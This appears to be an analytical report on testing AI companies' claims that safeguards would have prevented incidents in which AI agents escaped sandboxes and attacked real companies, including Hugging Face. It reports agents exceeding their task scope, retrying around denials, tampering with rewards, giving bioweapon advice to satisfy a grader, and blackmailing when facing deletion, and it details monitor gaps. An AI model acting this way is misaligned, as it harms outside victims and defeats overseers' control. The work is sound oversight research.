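The reviewers often disagreed about the same patient. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) analysed 383 reviews of 111 of the American deaths and 653 reviews of 191 British ones. Real differences between cases explained only 23% of the variation in the American ratings and 27% in the British ones. The rest came from noise and from some reviewers being stricter than others. All the reviewers had practised on sample records beforehand.

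Averaging reviews from several experts improves reliability if their errors are independent. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With the American figure of 0.23, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.47, and it takes 14 reviews to reach 0.8, a common target. But averaging does not remove errors that the reviewers share, such as hindsight bias. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues also found little evidence that reviewers' percentages match true probabilities, and recommended using them only to rank cases.

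Inconsistency among reviewers also produces too many extreme ratings. About 9% of the individual reviews in each country called the death probably or definitely preventable. After adjusting for the inconsistency, the researchers estimated that fewer than 1% of deaths belonged in that group. When one reviewer considers a death clearly preventable, the next will usually rate it as less so. A company that asks several experts whether a safeguard would have worked, then quotes only the most confident one, overstates the case for prevention in the same way.

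Lucian Leape, a co-author of the Institute of Medicine report that attributed 44,000 to 98,000 American deaths a year to medical errors, criticised Hayward and Hofer's methods. He thought the 0.5% figure was implausible, and suspected that many of the doctors wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to show that things were not so bad. Staff who judge their own company's safeguards have a similar motive. But according to *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, the studies behind the institute's estimate never formally assessed how reliable judgements of preventability were.

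*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of one committee's reviews of hospital deaths, found that reviewers agreed well on whether something had gone wrong but only fairly well on whether anyone could have prevented it. Expert opinion is therefore a poor way to test whether a monitor would have flagged an act, especially since a company can run the monitor on the act and see. It is more useful for judging what a person would have done, because nobody can rerun the incident with a different engineer on call.

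### Replaying a monitor over the logs

To replay a monitor, investigators give it the logs in order, showing it at each step only what it could have seen then. They note when it first raises a flag and whether that was before the harm. In its September assessment, Anthropic did this for the three incidents it had disclosed in July:

| Safeguard | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
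|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block misuse for hacking | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| "Auto mode", which checks each action before it runs | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |

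The hacking classifiers look best, but they would have stopped the runs almost as soon as they began. They reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise, and would presumably have blocked harmless runs of the same exercise too. Anthropic does not use these classifiers in its cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much. Its claim that they would have blocked the incidents therefore holds for a customer using a released model, but the company could not have run these tests with them on.

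When auto mode denies an action, the agent learns why and can try something else. The later events in the log would then have happened differently, so denying 66% of actions does not mean preventing 66% of the harm. Anthropic ran a few experiments to see what the models would do after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried simple variations, which auto mode also denied. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The internal model rarely tried again, but auto mode denied so few of its actions that it might not have prevented the harm.

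After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, which helps only if someone is there to answer. If denials were independent, three consecutive actions by Mythos 5 would have had a 29% chance of triggering this question, compared with 0.03% for the internal model.

The offline monitor's results depended on whether it had access to the model's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought from the Mythos 5 transcript, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. For the internal model, the reasoning revealed the incident, because the model eventually wrote that it had harmed a real company. The model recognised the company more than 400 actions after it began breaking into neighbouring systems, so the flag would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in. A company could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either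 run raises a flag, but that would produce more false alarms.

### Tuning and false alarms

After an incident, engineers naturally adjust their monitors until the monitors catch it. A replay over the same logs then shows only that the adjustment worked. Anthropic reports that the live monitors it built after the July incidents reliably catch the behaviour seen in those incidents. To find out whether the monitors would catch the next incident, the company needs cases that nobody used to build them, such as incidents at other companies or attacks staged by people who have not seen how the monitors work.

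A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything never misses an attack. Small false-alarm rates add up over long runs. The Mythos 5 incident took 1,881 actions. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance that it raises at least one false alarm in a harmless run of that length is

1 − 0.999^1881 ≈ 85%.

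To keep false alarms below 5% of such runs, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about one action in 37,000. It could wrongly flag more if the false alarms cluster in a few unusual runs. A company should measure false alarms on the same kind of run as the incident, because a monitor that never interrupts office work may still interrupt every hacking test.

A few runs without a false alarm are weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% for ten clean runs. A company needs 59 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. The same arithmetic applies when a safeguard has stopped every attack in a test.

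### Resampling from a point in the incident

In resampling, investigators copy the transcript up to a chosen point, change one thing, and let the model continue many times. They do the same without the change and compare how often the harmful act follows. Anthropic used this method to find out what might have stopped its models:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the internet was real | About 45% acted outside the sandbox, the same as without the hints |
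| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet | None continued with the original plan, but 22% looked for a simulated way to carry it out |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope just before the next action | 90% stopped, against none without it |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | 40% stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% acted against the target, against 69% without it |
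| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target's system forbidding access | 23% acted against the target |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | None acted against the target |
| Internal research model | Details that made the company look fictional | None backed off within ten turns, against 5.5% without the change |
| Internal research model | Permission and a command to give up, once its original target had shut down | All gave up within four turns |

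These results count against the claim that a more realistic environment would have prevented the Mythos 5 incident. Near the point where the model committed to its plan, the hints hardly changed what it did, although the share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission, which its developers and testers could have supplied in advance.

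The scope reminder also suggests that a safeguard's timing matters. In August, Anthropic asked its testing partners to state in every prompt what is off limits. That is sensible, but if three more turns of work can cut a reminder's effect from 90% to 40%, a sentence at the start of a run might have little effect hundreds of actions later. It might instead work better than these figures suggest, by keeping the model from misbehaving in the first place. Resampling from the middle of a run cannot show which is true, because by then the model is continuing from a record of its own misconduct.

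The case for giving the model a working way to end the task is stronger because a separate incident supports it. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task with a command that did not work. It tried to give up seven more times before and during its attack on a real system. If the command had worked the first time, the run would presumably have ended then.

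The internal model's decision to stop its attack was partly luck. It stopped in 5.5% of continuations from that point, each up to ten actions long. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

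Resampling results depend heavily on what researchers count. In one experiment, about 77% of one-turn continuations from a point in the Mythos 5 transcript proceeded with the plan. In another, about 45% of five-turn continuations from the same point acted outside the sandbox. Anthropic used Claude to simulate outside systems' responses and language models to classify most of the results. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, which is reasonable because a classifier's errors should affect both conditions similarly.

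#### How small samples limit the result

A few dozen runs can leave a prevention estimate very uncertain, as Opus 4.7's results show. Anthropic's percentages are consistent with 48 continuations of each version. Without the notice forbidding access, about 10 of the 48 included serious actions, such as trying to change data. With the notice, only 1 did. The lower limit on the probability of necessity, (*a* − *b*) / *a*, is therefore about 90%, which means that the missing notice was necessary for at least 90% of the serious actions. But the 95% confidence interval for that limit runs from roughly 25% to 99%, because the estimate depends heavily on a single case. The notice very probably helped, but it might have prevented anywhere from a quarter of such actions to nearly all of them.

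Running more continuations from the same point does not always add much precision, because continuations that share a long transcript tend to resemble one another. Anthropic noted in one experiment that more samples from the same actions would add little precision. Suppose researchers take 50 continuations from each of four points, and results from the same point have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 continuations then carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 49 × 0.3) ≈ 13 independent ones. Adding more starting points or more incidents would help much more.

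#### Model forensics

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* uses the term "model forensics" for investigating why a model did something alarming. The reason affects whether the model would have looked for another route if blocked. A simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough if a model deleted monitoring code because it was confused, but a model trying to escape oversight would look for a way around the filter.

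The post lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The rate fell to 18% after researchers removed a sentence from the prompt that told the model to consider what the situation implied for its goals. Much of the apparent self-preservation was therefore a response to that instruction.

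Investigators can also test what each explanation predicts. In 13% of runs of a coding task, Kimi K2 Thinking broke its instructions rather than fix a long list of errors. If it was avoiding work, it should have done this less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. It never chose a narrow review that would miss the shortcut, which it should have done if it was also hiding its conduct. The researchers concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence that it was deceptive, though they accept that it might have recognised that it was being tested.

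This work requires both a transcript and a snapshot of the files the agent was using. Even with both, investigators may be unable to restore websites and other live services to their earlier state. A company that wants to test prevention claims later has to save transcripts and snapshots before it knows which runs will matter.

### Rerunning the whole event

Rerunning an event from the beginning avoids starting with a model that has already gone wrong. Investigators rebuild the environment, run it many times with and without the safeguard, and compare how often harm occurs. Car makers have used similar simulations for years, and their results depend heavily on the assumptions.

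#### The Uber crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second to let the human operator take over. The operator had been looking down at her phone.

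The car was a Volvo XC90 with its own automatic emergency brakes, which were off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated what its brakes would have done in 20 versions of the crash, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, compared with about 39 mph in the real crash.

If those versions were a random sample, the success rate would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 95%. But Volvo chose the versions, and assumed perfect sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The confidence interval doesn't account for errors in these assumptions. The result also fits poorly with the system's stated limits. The NTSB writes that the system could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. From about 44 mph, the car would still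 be going at least 14 mph, but the simulated impacts were below 10 mph.

The simulation also did not test whether Volvo's braking system could have run alongside Uber's self-driving system. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo therefore showed how an ordinary XC90 might have performed, not how Uber's test car would have performed with Volvo's braking system on. The NTSB limited its claim to a standard XC90, writing that it "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. Uber later changed its radars' frequency and kept Volvo's system on, so the combination was possible but required engineering work.

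A physical test supports the claim better. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The test did not assume perfect sensors, as Volvo had, although it also used a standard car.

Uber ran a simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, six months after it happened. The new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber had changed the software after studying the crash, so this success was to be expected. Uber also reported that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, much slower than the 44 mph crash it had used to test detection.

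#### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, applied the method to many crashes at once. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that took place in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They then replaced one of the human drivers with Waymo's software, in 91 simulations:

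| Driver that Waymo replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move led to the crash | 52 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

In all the unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind.

The 82% is more informative than the 100%, because the software had to react to somebody else's mistake. Many fatal crashes begin when someone speeds, drives drunk or runs a red light, so a car that obeys traffic laws will avoid starting those crashes almost by definition.

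The choice of cases also favours Waymo, because human drivers failed to avoid every crash in the set. The set excludes the far more numerous occasions when humans avoided a crash, and Waymo's software might have failed on some of those. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that a widely used driverless car might have different crashes of its own, and that their results do not fully estimate its effect on safety. Testing a safeguard only on past incidents has the same weakness, because it cannot reveal new harm the safeguard might cause.

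The researchers, who all worked for Waymo, list other limits. They relied on police reports, ran each simulation once and did not model uncertainty in the reconstructions or in the software's performance. They also warn that judging the system by so few crashes could lead engineers to fit the system too closely to those crashes. Safe Home Alabama's *Waymo Simulated Real-World Crashes to Prove Its Self-Driving Cars Can Prevent Deaths*, a repost of a press summary, includes little of this caution and says that replacing either car "would nearly eliminate all deaths".

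The drivers who actually crashed are also easy to outperform, since some were probably distracted or drunk. In a later study, *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, Waymo added a model of a human driver as a benchmark in the same reconstructed crashes. This is a fairer test of a safeguard because it measures how much better the safeguard does than a reasonable alternative.

#### Anthropic's simulated reruns

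Anthropic built a hacking exercise like those in its incidents, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs (95% confidence interval about 75–87%). The rates for two newer models were lower, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 (about 24–39%) and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 (about 26–41%). Both clearly did better than Mythos 5, but the data cannot show which of the two is safer.

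Anthropic counted any of several severe actions towards the 82%, including faking an identity and deceiving a person, so the figure is not the chance that the original incident would happen again. Another AI system, the auditor, ran the exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

The exercise was also a simulation. In every run where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it had written that at least part of the situation was fake. It treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of those runs, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but described the people or companies it met as bots or actors. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, because a model that correctly recognises a simulation may behave better when the harm would be real. But Mythos 5 wrongly made the same judgement on the real internet, so the company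 cannot dismiss the 82%.

These reruns compare models and do not test whether a particular safeguard would have stopped Mythos 5. They are still relevant to Anthropic's belief that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. In a separate set of tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 59% of runs. Isolation would have had to be switched on and able to withstand such attempts.

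Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its current models carried it out. A model that it had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. The interval around that figure, roughly 26% to 52%, suggests about 50 runs. If each of the other models also had 50 runs, then by the rule of three, seeing no attacks is consistent with a true attack rate of up to 6%. At that rate, a test with 1,200 agents would have about 70 attackers.

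### Training with and without the suspected cause

The model that attacked the simulated Hugging Face came from a training experiment. Anthropic suspected that its incidents were partly due to flawed training tasks, which a model could complete by cheating or could not complete honestly. In August it reported training a model on 80 flawed tasks from its own collection, each of which a model had cheated on in a real training run or reviewers had found open to cheating. The company then tested this model in simulated incidents, along with the same model before the extra training and several released models.

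The model trained on flawed tasks broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked internal systems and outside companies. It also tampered with its reward and, to satisfy an automated grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the other models misbehaved to the same degree.

The experiment is good evidence that flawed training tasks can produce this kind of behaviour, but much weaker evidence that they produced it in Mythos 5. In that phase, the experimental model trained only on flawed tasks, which were a minority in normal training. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in April, it flagged just over 10% for problems of various kinds. A smaller share of flawed tasks might have a much smaller effect, or none. Some of the change from the earlier version of the model may also have come from additional training of any kind. Training another copy for as long on repaired versions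 of the same 80 tasks would help to show how much. Anthropic does not consider cheating in training the only cause of the incidents.

Anthropic also tested a remedy by taking a version of Mythos 5 from halfway through its training and training it further with more tasks designed to teach it to respect limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it for giving up. Anthropic then scored the models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The average was 5.2 for the halfway version, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. The last two started from the same halfway version, so this comparison is fairer than the one in August. But the score measures how a model reasons in simulations, and a lower score does not show that the model would have left the real systems alone.

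Anthropic had missed an earlier chance to learn this before releasing Mythos 5, when it trained one version with a few of these tasks and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now calls removing the tasks a mistake. The tests were too imprecise to show whether the tasks helped. The two versions also had different rewards, so even a clear difference in results would not have shown which change was responsible.

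## Grading the prevention claims that AI companies publish

Most prevention claims in published postmortems come with much less evidence than Anthropic's training experiments provide. For example, OpenAI claimed in a single sentence that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Readers who can't test this claim themselves still have to decide how much to trust it.

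### A standard for prevention claims

The standard below is a new synthesis of the methods for stating and testing counterfactuals, and no regulator has adopted it. A company that makes a prevention claim should:

1. Name the safeguard and its version, because "our monitoring" could refer to several systems of very different quality.
2. State whether the safeguard existed at the time and could have been on during that run.
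3. Describe the test and publish the data, including how many runs there were and how staff chose them.
4. Report how often the safeguard flags harmless runs of the same kind.
5. Estimate how long it would have taken to stop the agent after a flag, and compare this with the time left before the harm.
6. Consider what else the agent could have tried.
7. Give outsiders enough information to check the result.

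Companies seldom meet the last requirement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) calls companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish enough evidence for other scientists to form their own views. Her own team did not fully do this, because METR withheld the prompts and code behind its Hugging Face investigation.

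A reader can then grade the published evidence:

| Grade | What the company has published | Wording that this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | Only the claim | "We think this safeguard would have helped" |
| Mechanism explained | How the safeguard works and when it would have acted | "This filter blocks requests of the kind that started the attack" |
| Replayed | Results of running the safeguard over records of the incident | "It flagged 40 of the 60 dangerous actions" |
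| Tested with a control | Rates of harm in similar runs with and without the safeguard | "It cut attacks from 30% to 5% of runs, with 200 runs of each kind" |
| Independently reproduced | A similar result from outsiders who ran their own test | "An outside group found a similar reduction" |

The grade describes the evidence for a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. For example, Anthropic has not tested its belief that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents, but the belief is very plausible because the models reached the internet through a connection that someone had left open. A controlled test with ten runs might be less convincing than that argument. A high grade does not make up for failing the second requirement, because a well-tested safeguard is irrelevant to an incident if nobody could have used it.

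### OpenAI's four claims

| Claim | Published evidence | Grade | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production filters would have flagged the agents' outputs | A mention of "evaluations of these safeguards", without results | Mechanism explained | The test could not have run with the filters on |
| The production set-up can cut the tendency to attack infrastructure over 100-fold | A preliminary comparison with a simpler set-up | Tested with a control | Number of runs, original rate, prompts and product |
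| Automated review would have flagged most dangerous actions | A preliminary replay of some runs from the incident | Replayed | Number of runs, false alarms and what the agents would have done next |
| Current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach | A description of the monitoring and the alert procedure | Mechanism explained | What would have set off the page, false alarms and the response |

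OpenAI published no false-alarm rate for any of these safeguards, and no outside reproduction of the results.

#### Production filters

OpenAI may have run its filters on the July outputs, or it may have inferred the result from more general tests. Its wording fits both, so the lower grade is safer. Either way, the result would be unsurprising. Like Anthropic's hacking classifiers, these filters would presumably also have flagged agents that attacked only their assigned targets, so staff could not have learned from a flag that anything unusual was happening.

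#### The 100-fold reduction

The comparison of set-ups has the best evidence of the four, because OpenAI measured how models behaved with and without the safeguard. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the software and instructions from its products with the shorter, generic instructions it gives to research models.

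OpenAI credits the set-up used in ChatGPT with a drop of over 100-fold in one place, but elsewhere credits the set-up used in Codex, its coding agent, with a drop to less than 1% of the original rate. The two figures agree, so OpenAI may have run two experiments with similar results or named the wrong product once. Anyone repeating the test would need to know which. Both times, OpenAI also wrote that the rate "can" drop this far, which could describe a typical result or the best one.

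It takes many runs to establish a 100-fold drop. If models attacked infrastructure in 50% of runs with the generic instructions, such a drop would bring the rate down to 0.5%. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 600 runs with no attacks to be 95% confident that the new rate was no higher than that. If the original rate was 5%, it would need about 6,000. OpenAI doesn't report the original rate or the number of runs.

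The prompt from July is also missing. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, which companies can use unchanged or rewrite. OpenAI did not respond when she asked about the missing prompt. Readers therefore cannot tell how closely the generic instructions in the comparison match those the agents had in July.

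Even a real 100-fold reduction might not have prevented the breach. It would have cut the number of agents that joined the attack from roughly 700 to about seven. Those seven would have had much less help from one another, but a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and then shared them with the rest.

#### Automated review

Codex has an optional mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions before they run. The reviewer can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI tested this mode on some of the runs from the incident. It reports in one place that the reviewer would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions, and in another that the reviewer would have flagged most of them in each run tested.

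"Most" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, and the difference matters when hundreds of agents are trying. Suppose that an attack takes five dangerous actions, that the reviewer judges each one independently, and that any flag ends the agent's run. With 700 agents, the chance that at least one completes the attack is:

| Share of dangerous actions flagged | Chance for one agent | Chance that at least one of 700 succeeds |
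|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.00003% | 0.02% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because other agents could copy anything that one agent got past the reviewer, and a blocked agent could try something else if its run continued. OpenAI reports no experiments on what the agents would have done after a block.

#### Earlier alerts

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring, which reads models' chains of thought, "would have caught the initial relevant activity" and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The precise timing suggests that staff ran the monitor on the records, but OpenAI does not describe such a test or identify the activity. Agents first reached the internet from the repaired server early on July 8, a little over three days before they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. If the monitor had caught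 that first step, OpenAI could have claimed three days' warning. "More than a day" may just be cautious wording, or the monitor may have missed the first signs.

A day's warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the run continue after the June 27 alert, two weeks before the breach. When OpenAI did act, on July 19, it stopped the active ExploitGym runs soon after it began investigating and had blocked the test completely by the next day. But it didn't report shutting down all work with that family of research models until July 23, and it found one more version running on July 29. A day would probably have been enough to stop ExploitGym, but it might not have been enough to stop every agent that could reach Hugging Face, because the attacking agents came from several cybersecurity evaluations.

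OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It expects them to pause the work if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have made more difference than the new monitor, because the responders on June 27 confirmed that the agents' activity was real and so would have had to pause the run.

Staff are less likely to keep following the rule if the monitor often pages them over false alarms. Anthropic found a similar problem with its training tasks. Its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives and left the tasks in use.

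The claim is also about a monitor that OpenAI revised after studying the incident, so it cannot show that OpenAI had an adequate monitor available in July. Only replaying the July runs through its older monitor could show that.

### Anthropic's claims

| Claim | Published evidence | Grade | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models "would have blocked" the behaviour | None in July, then a replay in September | Asserted, later replayed | Which safeguards and versions |
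| Auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents | A replay and a few resampled continuations | Replayed | Few continuations, no false-alarm rate |
| New live monitors reliably catch the behaviour | A replay without figures | Replayed | No results on unfamiliar incidents |
| Isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents | The models used an open connection | Mechanism explained | Whether the models would have broken out |
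| A prompt with clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet | None in July, then resampling with a later reminder | Asserted | No test with the limits in the original prompt |
| Training controls "may have prevented" worse incidents | A model trained on flawed tasks | Mechanism explained | No model trained normally but without the controls |

#### "Would have blocked"

In its July 30 prevention claim, Anthropic described its usual safeguards as classifiers and monitoring that prevent misuse, but it did not specify which ones it meant or mention a test. When it ran a test almost six weeks later, it found that the hacking classifiers would have ended all three runs, but that the offline monitor would probably have missed the most serious one. The July claim was therefore right about the classifiers but too broad.

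The September evidence for the classifiers is good. They react without waiting for a person to respond, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session, which stops the agent from looking for another route. Anthropic found that the classifiers flagged many turns before the models reached the public internet. It also scored the models' actions separately from the instructions, which showed that the classifiers were not reacting only to a prompt about hacking.

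Anthropic tested the classifiers from Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, but it gives no results for those that shipped with Opus 4.7, the model that got into a real company's database. The July claim also covers only "generally available" models. In August, Anthropic wrote that some partners have access to Claude Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards and that it was still developing safety practices for them. The July claim gives Fable 5 customers some reassurance, but it does not apply to those partners.

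#### "May have prevented"

In August, Anthropic wrote that it suspected its quality control of training tasks "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents", and added that flaws in the same work may have contributed to the incidents that did occur. Later in the same post, it made a stronger claim that the evidence supports less well, calling this work "a major reason" why its released models are unlikely to seek rewards in more dangerous ways.

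Anthropic presented its model trained on 80 flawed tasks as a way to see what a model without these protections would do. But a company without quality control would train on a mix of good and bad tasks. The experiment therefore supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how much worse Anthropic's released models would have been without them.

Anthropic may already have what it needs for a better comparison. In February, it undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that did not mention a reviewer. If Anthropic kept the abandoned version, it could train that version further without the fix, then test it and the fixed model in the same simulated incidents. This would show the effect of one specific fix on a real training run.

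Luck may also explain the absence of worse incidents. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. By the same standard, his remark is also an assertion, but he knows the company from the inside. Anthropic's resampling also gives his view some support, because the research model that stopped its attack usually continued when researchers restarted it from the same point. Luck and good training could both have played a part.

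### Safeguards that were off on purpose

Both companies switched off their hacking filters to find out what their models could do without them, which makes it awkward to claim that the filters would have prevented the incidents. With the filters on, ExploitGym would have measured how well the filters worked, and OpenAI would have learned little about the models' abilities. So the claim amounts to saying that the incident would not have happened if OpenAI had not run this test.

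Suppose a car maker disconnects a car's brakes for a crash test, and the car rolls through a fence and injures someone. The company could truthfully say that working brakes would have prevented the injury. But it could not have run the test with the brakes connected, so investigators would ask why the fence didn't stop the car. Anthropic accepted this point in July when it wrote that testing without the usual safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

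The claim is still useful to customers who want to know whether a product they use could attack a stranger's servers, because the filters are normally on when they use it. To reassure them, a company should show how well the filters work in ordinary use, including against people who try to get around them. Readers should not also treat the claim as an excuse for the test.

Other safeguards could have stayed on. A company can tell a model which systems are off limits, watch its network traffic, and end the run if it leaves the test environment, all without stopping it from hacking its assigned target. Anthropic now runs its internal hacking evaluations with a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Strict instructions might make a model more cautious and lower its score, but a company could measure this effect by running solvable tasks with and without those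 instructions.

The 100-fold result is therefore awkward for OpenAI. The production set-up includes instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and adding a few paragraphs to a prompt takes almost no effort. Stronger evidence that these instructions would have worked makes it harder to justify leaving them out. OpenAI ran the comparison only after the incident, so it may not have known how large the effect was. But it already used such instructions in its products to reduce this kind of behaviour, which suggests that it expected them to help.

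### Harms that never happened

Companies also credit their safeguards with preventing harms that never occurred. These claims are harder to grade because there is no incident to replay. If no catastrophe happened, it might be because the models couldn't cause one, because they weren't inclined to, or because a safeguard stopped them.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* separates these explanations. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it separately assesses how likely they are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would stop the harm if they were. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice, but only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they did.

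METR's reviewers also gave the safeguards limited credit. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed opinion about Anthropic's evidence, not a separate test.

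A calculation with invented numbers shows why the explanation matters. Suppose that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Without the safeguards, the risk would double to 0.2%. If a more capable model raised the first figure from 2% to 50%, the risk would rise to 2.5% even with the same safeguards. A company that attributed the original 0.1% to its safeguards would badly underestimate the risk from such a model.

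In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR accepted that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. Models have become far more capable since then. This kind of argument has to be made again for each new model, and at some point it will fail.

A period without incidents is some evidence of safety. In a March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the model had not already been in use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable for problems that would show up often. But by the rule of three, six weeks without an incident rule out only a rate above about one incident every two weeks. They are almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in ten years,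 and they cannot show why nothing happened.

Before a company credits a safeguard with preventing incidents, it needs evidence that something tested the safeguard. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside systems that were off limits. This would be good evidence for the sandbox if models had made 500 serious attempts and all had failed, but if no model had tried, it would be evidence about the models' behavior instead. Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts. A company that regularly published how many attempts each safeguard blocked, and what the models did next, would give readers much better evidence than a record of months without incidents.

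Outside reviewers can also accept a company's conclusion while doubting part of the argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That threshold is meant to give the company time to prepare before the risk becomes high, so low risk does not settle whether Anthropic should already have been preparing.

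### The case for publishing early

The companies' best defence is that early disclosure with preliminary evidence is better than silence. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, one day after discovering the connection, and Anthropic began a search two days later. Anthropic found victims, at least two of which had not noticed the attacks. If OpenAI had waited until its technical report was ready on August 26, Anthropic might have started looking five weeks later than it did.

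Competitors also learn about safety work largely from what other companies publish. Cotra explains that sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. If every claim had to pass a controlled test before publication, companies would publish less and competitors would learn less. OpenAI's 100-fold figure is poorly documented, but it gives other companies a good reason to test their own instructions.

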